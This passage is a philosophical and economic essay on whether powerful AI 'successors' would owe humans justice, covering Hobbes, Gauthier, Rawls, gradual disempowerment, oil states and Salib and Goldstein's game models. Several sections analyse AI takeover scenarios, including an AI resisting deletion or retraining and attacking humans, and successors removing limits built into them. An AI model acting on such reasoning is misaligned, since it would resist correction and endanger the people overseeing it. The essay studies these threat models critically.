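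The second premise looks plausible for mature successors, although one formal model makes it look easier to establish than it is. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts an economic model of a "jungle", in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without loss to itself. In the only equilibrium, an AI stronger than any single human takes everything, unless it has all it wants before the resources run out. But the model assumes that coalitions cannot form, and Hobbes's case for equality rested largely on coalitions.

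Suppose that an AI is a thousand times as strong as one person, and that strength adds up. Then 1,001 people acting together could overpower it. But the AI could copy itself, and eight million copies, which would take about 23 doublings, would match all eight billion humans. Real strength does not add up so neatly, and the copies would need chips and electricity that humans might control. Still, the example shows why Hobbes's equality might not last. Weak people could always combine against a strong person, who could not copy himself as an AI could. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it is an open question whether even an AI with roughly human abilities would be our equal in Rawls's sense, since it could easily divide into many agents.

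### Whether justice depends on equal power

David Gauthier accepted the first premise and built a moral theory on it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to. People gain by cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating while the others kept their word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, Gauthier's solution is that people disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition can win each other's trust, and so do better than cheats. He allowed that this works only among beings whose abilities are roughly equal or complementary. A party that would gain most by coercing a weaker one has no reason, under his theory, to refrain.

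Gauthier did give the weak some protection. Under a condition he adapted from John Locke, the parties cannot bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. Suppose humans alone would produce 10 units of wealth, successors alone would produce 990, and the two together would produce 1,010. Gauthier's later bargaining rule takes each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could have gained, and makes the smaller proportion as large as possible. Here the rule divides the extra 10 units equally, leaving humans with 15 and successors with 995.

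But successors who could seize the humans' 10 units without losing anything would have 1,000 without any agreement. They would do better under Gauthier's terms only if cooperation produced more than 20 extra units, because their half would then exceed the 10 they could seize. The Lockean condition therefore protects humans only if the successors already want to be fair or gain a good deal from human cooperation. Without such a condition, the bargain might follow what Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

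Gauthier's theory derives duties from self-interest, so anyone who has a duty also has a motive to fulfil it. This is an attraction of the theory, but it also means that the duty disappears when the motive does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that such a contract includes only those who can contribute to society or threaten to destabilise it, which could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Martha Nussbaum makes this objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She starts instead from what a creature needs to live a dignified life of its own kind, whether or not it can repay anyone. On her view, humans and dogs would have claims of justice on successors even if they had nothing to offer them.

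Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, used future generations as a counterexample to the view that justice applies only between parties of roughly equal power. People alive today can ruin the climate for people born two centuries from now, who can do nothing in return, yet most of us think we can treat later generations unjustly. Barry also thought that we normally regard justice as especially relevant where power is very unequal.

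A defender of the first premise could reply that these are all duties of humanity rather than justice, but it is much easier to believe that the premise is false. On the defender's view, holding slaves would be unjust only if they could rebel, and would otherwise be merely unkind. A slaveholder could then make slavery less unjust by restraining the slaves more securely.

Hume writes that the superiority of "civilized Europeans" over Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the position of the strong species, so Europeans threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests they were wrong about their position. Even someone who accepts that justice requires rough equality of power has reason to distrust that premise in practice, since the strong party usually decides whether the other is weak enough to fall outside justice.

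Power has no role in Immanuel Kant's theory, which *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (Risse, 2018) applies to a superintelligence. On this account, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so a being that treats them as mere tools contradicts itself, however powerful it is. If this is correct, Risse writes, a superintelligence might be a model of ethical behaviour, and humans would probably be rational enough to qualify for its protection.

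The doubtful step in Kant's argument is the move from valuing my own power of choice to valuing yours. I value my eyesight because I see with it, and this does not commit me to valuing everyone else's. A successor might likewise value its own power of choice without valuing anyone else's. Risse admits that many capable philosophers have rejected the argument, and concludes that the matter is far from settled.

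The disagreement is older than Kant. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes the theory that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God. Hobbes thought that God's power alone gave him the right to do as he liked with people. Philosophers who ask whether an all-powerful machine would have duties are asking what theologians asked about God.

Rawls is harder to place, because he lists rough equality among the circumstances of justice but bases equal standing on moral personality, which means having the two moral powers. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain, he sets the minimum low and does not give people more standing for having these powers to a higher degree. An undeveloped capacity is enough, so children have equal standing too.

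Rawls also tried to keep threats out of the bargain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it, their intelligence or their strength. Someone who might turn out to be either a human or a successor would hardly agree to let successors enslave humans. On this part of Rawls's theory, humans would have claims whatever the balance of power. However, the successors would also have to be capable of having duties. Roden's self-altering "hyperplastic" agent might have no sense of justice, in which case it could not owe us anything.

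Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that the two parts of Rawls's theory fit together because the circumstances of justice explain why self-interested agents have reason to accept rules of justice. Artificial persons might be able to cooperate on fair terms without needing to, as Aristotle thought that gods had no need to live in a city. If so, the first premise is false as a claim about who has duties, but something close to it may be true of self-interested motives. Successors who enslaved humans would wrong them, even if they had no selfish reason to stop.

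The paper also draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that principles that depend on facts rest on deeper principles that do not. Rules designed for mortal beings who live in one body might not suit a society that includes beings who can copy themselves. People would then have to work out new rules from their basic ideas of fairness and freedom, which would still apply.

### What might move successors to comply

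Even a successor that accepted Rawls's method might leave humans out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that people who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. AIs might overlook humans in the same way. Rawls could answer that humans have the two moral powers and cows do not, which is a good reason to think successors would owe humans justice. But successors would be the ones applying the test, and they could demand more than humans have. The paper adds that even if AIs discovered a true moral code forbidding harm to humans, they might not follow it, because selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in humans and might do so in AIs.

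Artificial persons would probably understand human life well enough to treat us justly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that an artificial person trained on an enormous amount of human writing might be better at reasoning from our standpoint than we would be at reasoning from its standpoint. But it could also use that understanding to exploit us, as a confidence trickster does with his victims.

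Greater knowledge may not improve successors' motives. A blog post (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes two opposing views. On the first, which it associates with Kant, the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. On the second, which is Hume's, a rational being can want anything at all. Hume's view prevails in popular debate about superintelligence. One reason to expect desires not to change is that if an agent let its goals change, its future self would no longer pursue its present ones. A successor that began with no concern for humans would then have a reason to stay that way. This also gives some hope, because a successor that began with real concern for humans would have a reason to keep it.

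Prudence might also restrain successors. The Melians told the Athenians that it was in Athens's interest to preserve a practice of fair dealing that the weak could benefit from, because Athens might fall one day and its enemies would then take revenge. The Athenian envoys replied that they were content to take the risk. Twelve years later Athens surrendered to Sparta. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. The Melians' argument would work on successors only if they thought that they might one day be at the mercy of someone stronger, and that this stronger party would care how they had treated humans. Rival successors or a later generation of successors might become that stronger party, but it is harder to see why they would care about the treatment of humans.

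Risse suggests that if there were several superintelligences, they might be in Hobbes's state of nature towards one another and submit to some shared authority. He thinks it is unclear whether that would benefit humans. Superintelligences could agree to respect one another's interests and still exploit humans. But weak groups have sometimes gained by dividing strong ones. Hume thought that men, when united, had the force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" and share the rights of society. He credited women's charms, and humans may have no similar influence over machines.

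### Five limits on human rulers

Human rulers are manageable partly because they can be killed, as Hobbes pointed out. They also die of natural causes, so people who cannot overthrow a tyrant can at least outlive him. And they sleep, so for several hours a day they have to trust their guards. Hobbes observed that even people who live under laws and armed officers lock their doors at night.

Rulers also need helpers, because a person can be in only one place at a time. Others have to collect the taxes and fire the guns, and they may refuse. How far successors could do without human labour is a large, separate question. Most rulers also share their subjects' sentiments to some degree. They feel pity and shame, want to be admired, and can guess what their subjects will not tolerate. Finally, rulers learn slowly. A dictator cannot acquire a general's thirty years of experience in a week, so he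 has to rely on generals whose advice he cannot fully check.

The three routes to succession would remove these limits to different degrees:

| Limit on human rulers | Modified humans | Emulations | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Later, but accidents and assassins can still kill | Removed while backup copies survive and someone can run them | Removed on the same condition |
| Sleep | Reduced at most | A copy may need rest, but copies can take turns | Removed |
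| Need for helpers | Mostly remains | Copies could replace officials, and robots would have to replace soldiers and repairers | As for emulations |
| Shared sentiments | Remain unless someone alters them | Present at first, but open to editing | Present only if design or training produces them |
| Slow learning | Reduced if enhancement improves memory and reasoning | Reduced further if minds run faster and merge memories, as Moravec expected | Largely removed if copies can share what one of them learns |

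Modified humans would keep most human limits. The biggest political change might be their longer lives, since a ruler who stayed vigorous for five centuries could outlast twenty generations of opponents.

Emulations might be more dangerous than their human origins suggest. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, fear for one's safety, and the desire for reputation. A faithful copy of a human brain would have all three. An emulated dictator with a million loyal copies would have a human tyrant's motives but few of his limits. An AI might not care about reputation, but it could still compete for resources. Hobbes's reason for striking first could also apply to it, since that requires only that a being wants to survive and cannot trust its neighbours.

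Successors would also have weaknesses that human rulers do not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons would not be vulnerable to bodily coercion in the way that we are, but could be harmed in other ways. Artificial minds would need electricity, for example. Identical copies are also likely to share the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one might work on all of them.

Engineers could build in substitutes for the human limits, such as a fixed date on which a system stops running, or tasks that it cannot carry out without a person's help. These would be weaker in one respect than a limit like death, which no human ruler has escaped, because successors who controlled their own design could remove any limit their makers had given them.

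## What happens to people when states no longer need them

Rulers may have to bargain with people who are too weak to fight them. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the 1340s, the surviving peasants were no better armed than before, but landlords were short of labour and had to offer better terms. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, with little lasting success. Conversely, two hostile states with nuclear weapons may be roughly equal in power even though neither needs anything the other produces.

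Dependence is a separate constraint from rough equality and might outlast it. Rulers have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and believers, and have often had to give them something in return. Successors far stronger than humans might do the same while they needed humans to run their power stations. But dependence alone is a weak protection. Slaveholders depended heavily on their slaves, and the Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers but did not allow them free elections. People who are needed have reason to expect food and some bargaining power, but anything more depends on whether they can withhold their help.

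### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of civilisation without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing to hand it over. The argument starts from two ways institutions stay responsive to people. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. The second influence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it.

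In the economy, people can usually buy things because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI could do almost all mental work more cheaply, there might be no other work for people to move to. Their wages might not show much sign of this beforehand. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

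The figures for wages and spending are reliable, but they come from an economy in which machines have mostly made workers more productive. The claim that AI will replace workers instead is a forecast. Even if it does, the loss of human spending wouldn't necessarily follow, because human shareholders could spend the profits.

People might lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of present-day use of AI assistants, suggests that unaided workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs. If those teams won because they were faster, but their work reflected the assistant's values more than the person's, a growing share of important work would diverge from what people want. This scenario is conjecture.

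States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on educating a child who later pays $500,000 in taxes. The education pays for itself even if the government cares nothing for children. If a machine will do that child's future job, the government loses money on the school and will keep it open only out of kindness or because voters insist. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states' reliance on their citizens was a key reason why institutions became more inclusive. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. This history is evidence that being needed helps people gain rights, but it is not enough on its own, since the Soviet Union also needed workers and soldiers and still denied them political freedom.

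The argument about force relies less on history. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would no longer have to worry about mutiny or refused orders if the machines were reliable. Unreliable machines would endanger the government as well as the public.

Culture has depended on people to hold and pass on ideas. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would run out of believers, or its believers would lose to their neighbours. AI systems that write, recommend and read for one another could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

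This is the most speculative part of the argument, since it rests on an analogy between ideas and living things. Sydney is also a poor example of culture without people, because it spread through human users who found it fascinating.

### How one loss could speed the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, would move the problem elsewhere. People who had lost their economic power would now rely on the state for their living, just as the state stopped relying on their taxes. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. A country that held back on AI could fall behind its rivals.

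The main historical evidence for this step is that money has often bought political and cultural influence, as in the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, but they were responding to voters and doctors, whom they still needed. The case therefore doesn't show what governments would do if they no longer needed those people. The paper shows that the feedback could run in the harmful direction, but not how strong it would be.

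### What oil states show

The nearest real cases are rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income, such as oil revenue, that they do not have to raise from their citizens. Ross's (2015) review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, to increase some kinds of corruption, and to help trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

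A minority of researchers think this "resource curse" is a statistical illusion. Bad government might lead countries to extract more oil, rather than oil leading to bad government. Ross answers that bad government deters investors. Rich democracies receive about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries, which should make the curse look weaker than it is. Most of the oil-rich countries that never became democratic are in the Middle East and North Africa, so regional history could be part of the explanation. However, several studies still find the effect after controlling for all differences between countries that don't change over time.

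Two other findings make it harder to apply the resource curse to AI. Oil's effect on dictatorships seems to have emerged only after the 1970s, and petroleum is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. If non-tax revenue alone harmed democracy, the effect should be older and extend to other resources. Oil's effect on established democracies is also unclear. Some studies find that it stabilises them, others find that it does not, and a few suggest that the result depends on wealth and strong institutions. The oil evidence therefore gives more reason to fear that AI revenue would prolong existing dictatorships than that it would end established democracies.

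Oil does not always leave people poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor.

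Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to win over its supporters. Across many countries, oil-rich governments that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich governments that did not. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have the same effect, probably because welfare doesn't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats also did not have this effect in oil-poor states, where rulers had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

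Rulers may therefore look after people whose taxes they don't need, but only if they fear those people. Giving them a little may be worse than giving them nothing. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) found that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people were the most effective at keeping the peace.

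### When the revenue comes from machines

AI could make rulers even less dependent on their subjects than oil does. An oil-funded dictator still needs guards, officials and spies. If machines did these jobs, he would need neither his subjects' taxes nor their service. Rulers might also lose the fear of unrest that helped Omanis, because a government that could use AI to monitor every conversation might break up a movement before it became dangerous. People in an oil state can sometimes emigrate to a country that wants their labour, but if machines replaced workers everywhere, no country would have that reason to take them.

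In other respects AI might leave a government weaker than oil does. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies approached governments for access to a resource in the ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource. If the government demands a larger share, an AI company might move its computing elsewhere or cut off the service, which an oil field can't do. The company could then hold the power that an oil state's rulers have, and the government might still want its citizens' support.

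*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states keep order by threatening people, but threats may not work on autonomous software, which also lacks the loyalty and sense of honour that a strong state inspires in its followers. A dictator would have to worry about AI systems he could not control and a growing number of resentful people without work. This is a good reason to doubt that automated dictatorships would be stable. It is less reassuring for ordinary people, because the public would not necessarily gain control of the machines if a dictator lost it.

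*Position* recommends that governments pass token taxes early, before they lose their incentive to help citizens. The timing makes sense, because voters can demand more while the state still needs them. But a token tax is itself revenue from machines, and a government that depended on it would be a rentier state. The tax would protect people better if the law required most of the money to go directly to them and was hard to reverse.

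### The aristocracy and the ownership of capital

Matthew Barnett, one of the writers Kulveit criticised for encouraging succession, has argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compares it to the aristocracy's loss of influence because of the industrial revolution, which few people regret. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, since a growing economy can make everyone richer, and industry made most other people better off. Barnett thinks that humans could likewise prosper alongside more powerful AIs, which might be moral patients with goals of their own. Humans would live off their property, as retired people do now.

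The British record supports part of this. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used the wills and estates of hereditary peers to show that their economic decline began only after the First World War, long after industrialisation had changed the country. Their decline also followed that of the rest of the rich, whose share of wealth shrank over the twentieth century. So a group can lose its dominance and stay wealthy for generations. Britain is a favourable example, though. Russian aristocrats who lost power in 1917 soon lost their estates too.

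British aristocrats also had advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. They could take jobs in banks, and their children could marry the children of manufacturers. The people who replaced them had similar needs and much the same idea of a decent life. Pensioners are safe partly because the workers who support them have parents and expect to grow old. An AI would have neither of these reasons to protect people who had stopped working.

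Ownership would help humans most if they began with nearly all the capital and it grew as fast as the AIs' capital. Suppose humans start with 99% of the world's capital and AIs with 1%, but human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 10%, because AIs invest better and spend less on themselves. After about 99 years, each side owns half, and humans are about 125 times as rich as when they started. After another 99 years, humans own only 1%, though they are richer still.

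These humans would have lost power without becoming poor, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They might still be short of things machines cannot make more of, such as land. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, owners of 1% of the wealth could afford only about 1% of the land. Humans who already owned land could keep it unless a government taxed it heavily. In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford to live.

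The example assumes that somebody enforces human property rights throughout those two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who warn that humans might become too weak to preserve such rights. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which the only humans who still matter economically are the tiny fraction who own robots, in places where the law still lets humans own machines more intelligent than themselves. A share's value depends on a court's willingness to enforce the owner's claim on the company. Capital therefore protects its owners only while the state has some reason to listen to them, and most people today own little capital.

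Millidge, another writer whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, also uses the English landed aristocracy, but to show that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. This is compatible with Barnett's argument, which is about living standards rather than power. Barnett has shown that a group can live well long after losing power, but not that humans would stay comfortable once their comfort depended entirely on a state that others controlled.

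### Resistance and institutional decay

People might resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. Textile workers in England smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička adds that the workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals who may organise well, and that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds. People might also react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur.

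This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to expect a different outcome, because the early machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early, when the harm would still be hard to see.

Governments might also lose the ability to act on public anger. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines advanced AI systems that direct attention to whatever is most dramatic. An economist who can forecast rare crises might leave the ministry because her managers keep moving her to the latest emergency. With fewer such people, officials would rely more on AI and so get less practice judging for themselves. Eventually nobody in the ministry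 could challenge the system's advice, and the values engineers had built into it years earlier would continue to guide policy.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from equations he devised rather than the records of real governments, so they show what his assumptions imply and are not a forecast. The idea that skills fade without practice is more plausible than the dates. The remedies he proposes are intentionally inefficient, and include protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions themselves.

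### When a loss of influence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it. Both conditions could hold even while people were numerous and well fed. Handing many decisions to AI would not be enough, because people often delegate and later change their minds.

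The paper separates how much influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of it. It represents present influence by a number H between 0 and 1, which is a conceptual aid and not a measurement. The chance of avoiding permanent loss is Q = 1 − P(E | F), where E is the permanent loss of influence and F is a hazardous process, such as heavy reliance on AI.

Suppose that in one country AI makes most decisions, so H is 0.2, but trained officials could take over within a month and the army answers to an elected government, so Q might be 0.9. In another country people still make most decisions and H is 0.7, but the government is dismissing the last officials who could manage without AI and has automated its army, so Q might be 0.4. People in the second country have more influence today, but they are much more likely to lose it permanently.

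By this test, the oil states do not show that people's loss of influence would be permanent, since even a dictatorship that has lasted fifty years may fall. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but they give better reasons to expect it than to think people could never recover from it. The argument that it would be permanent depends mostly on automated security forces and on the disappearance of people who know how to govern.

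## Whether law, property and trade would restrain successors

A frail pensioner can keep a valuable house because the police and courts will protect it from her stronger neighbours. The officers need not like her or share any of her views. Some writers hope that law could protect humans from successors in the same way, even if successors were far more powerful and cared about entirely different things.

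### Law among agents with different values

Hanson defends this hope in *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009. He asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would look for low prices, people they liked, and safety from theft and violence, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answered survey questions about their values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots on similar grounds. While robots are about as capable as humans, people should want productive partners who obey the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and will need robots to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, he expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

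Successors might obey law that protects humans because they would fear the consequences of breaking it. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that short people don't kill all the tall people partly because blond people might be next, so short blond people would no longer feel safe. Another reason is that short people have tall friends. Successors who robbed humans would similarly show one another that a large enough group can take whatever it wants from a smaller one.

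In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to loot a minority has to persuade a majority, weighted by power, to abandon the commitment at the same time. Everyone he approaches risks punishment for joining him, so they have good reason to report him. Humans could therefore be safe even if they were very weak and nobody pitied them, provided that power was spread among many strong agents who had reason to fear one another.

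Grace also describes when this protection would fail. An agent stronger than everyone else combined would need no allies, and three agents who together had that much power could conspire more easily than millions. A clear dividing line between humans and robots would also be dangerous. If everyone expected the law to stop applying at that line, robots could join an attack on humans without plotting it together, and robbing humans would set little precedent for robbing robots. Grace therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, and warns against giving humans and robots separate legal systems.

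History suggests that Hanson's argument has a serious weakness, because strong groups can maintain law among themselves without extending it to the weak. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between planters for generations while treating slaves as property, and the planters did not become the next victims. European settlers often respected one another's titles to land they had taken from its earlier inhabitants. Successors could draw a similar line between themselves and humans, since the difference between a human body and a computer program is at least as obvious as the differences these groups relied on.

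The protection would also have to last. If successors had a one in a thousand chance each year of ceasing to enforce human rights, the chance that they would still be enforcing them without interruption after a thousand years would be about 37%. Hanson could reply that the alternative is even less reliable. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which engineers prove that AI systems will always have benign values, and that any systems those AIs build will have them too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts. That is probably easier than proving anything about the values of every later generation, but somebody would still have to enforce the contracts after the older generation became weak.

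### Why both sides might strike first

Hanson assumes that successors already have a working legal system that includes humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how humans and AI systems could reach such a system from the present, in which companies own the AI systems. They consider an AI with roughly human abilities that plans strategically and has different goals from its owner.

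An owner would want to delete or retrain an AI that uses expensive computers for purposes the owner doesn't share. The law allows this, and the police would help if the AI resisted. But deletion or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its current goals, so it has reason to resist and to disable anyone who might help the owner.

Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. The numbers measure how well each side does:

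| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is therefore better for AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

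The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that attacking has the advantage over defending and that the winner gains more from seizing the loser's resources than it loses in the fighting. An AI whose attack would probably fail would do better to wait. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model therefore shows what could restrain two sides that were already likely to fight, but gives less reason to think that humans and AIs would be likely to fight.

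### Rights to contract, property and redress

Punishment alone would not deter an AI that already expected deletion. A law against deleting AI systems or changing their goals would give them something to lose, but it would disadvantage humans, who would be tempted to repeal it. The law might not work even while it was in force. Suppose that a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would submit to working for humans only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans would want this only if they got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 would satisfy both.

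The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it.

Salib and Goldstein propose much smaller contracts. People could offer an AI some computing time to use as it liked, and the AI could design a vaccine in return. The AI would need a right to enforce the contract, or people could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time. It would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could threaten to destroy it to get better terms. Corporations have all these rights, although their aims often conflict with those of their customers.

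These rights would make punishment useful, because an AI that owned property could be fined. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to them, such as keeping records of computing use and not buying weapons. They would withhold rights to reproduction, self-improvement and privacy, since these could let AIs gain power very quickly or in secret. They leave open whether AIs should have political rights.

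They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce can reconcile people with different aims, but neither side in these cases could have replaced the other's workers with machines.

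### Repeated trade in numbers

A single exchange can be a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose that a human and an AI agree to swap computing time for a medical discovery, and no court will enforce the deal. Four numbers describe the possible results for each of them:

- T = 5 is the temptation, which a party gets by taking the other's goods and giving nothing in return.
- R = 3 is the reward that each gets if both keep the bargain.
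- P = 1 is the punishment, which each gets if neither delivers.
- S = 0 is what a party gets if it delivers and the other cheats.

If two parties meet only once, each does better by cheating, but if they expect to keep meeting, each can threaten to stop dealing with a partner who cheats. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received in the next round. δ is low for a party that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

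Honest trade that continues indefinitely is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating once and never trading again is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold discount factor here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest trade is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At 0.4, honest trade is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so a rational party cheats. In Salib and Goldstein's version, courts make keeping the bargain better even in a single exchange, because a cheat who has to pay damages is left with 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from honest trade.

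This can work even if the two parties dislike each other and want different things, but the cheated party must survive and be able to withhold something the cheat wants. The formula also gives 0.5 with the figures from the attack game, but that result is misleading because a party that has been destroyed cannot refuse the next deal.

### When removing the other side pays

Salib and Goldstein model the possibility that one side permanently removes the other. Either side can end the series of trades by attacking, which gains it 5,000, while each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so they conclude that peaceful exchange is the better strategy in the long run.

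They leave out discounting, which they note would increase the number of rounds needed. Discounting can also mean that no number of rounds is enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor, δ, is above 0.9994. If the parties trade every day, they can meet this condition even if they value next year's gains at only about 80% of this year's. If they trade once a year, a party that discounts the future by just 0.1% a year would attack.

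Reaching the 1,667th trade doesn't make the parties safe either. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade, but a real attacker could trade for years, keep much of what it had gained, and then attack. The three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix depends on the same assumption. Two parties who cooperate throughout each earn 4 a round, or 12 in total, and an attacker earns 10. But a party that cooperated twice, kept its 8 and then attacked would have 18. Past profits give a party no reason to hold back. To hold back, it must expect future trade to be worth more than an attack, and the gain from attacking may grow as the other side gets richer.

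Conquest can also bring lasting gains. Suppose that successors gain 3 units a year from trading with humans, but could instead gain 8 units a year by taking the land and energy that humans use. A war to remove humans would cost C units, once. If δ is the successors' discount factor, they gain by fighting when 8/(1 − δ) − C > 3/(1 − δ), or C < 5/(1 − δ). They would accept a war that cost up to 50 units at a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 500 at 0.99. More patient successors would therefore be more willing to fight, even though patience makes cheating less attractive in ordinary trade.

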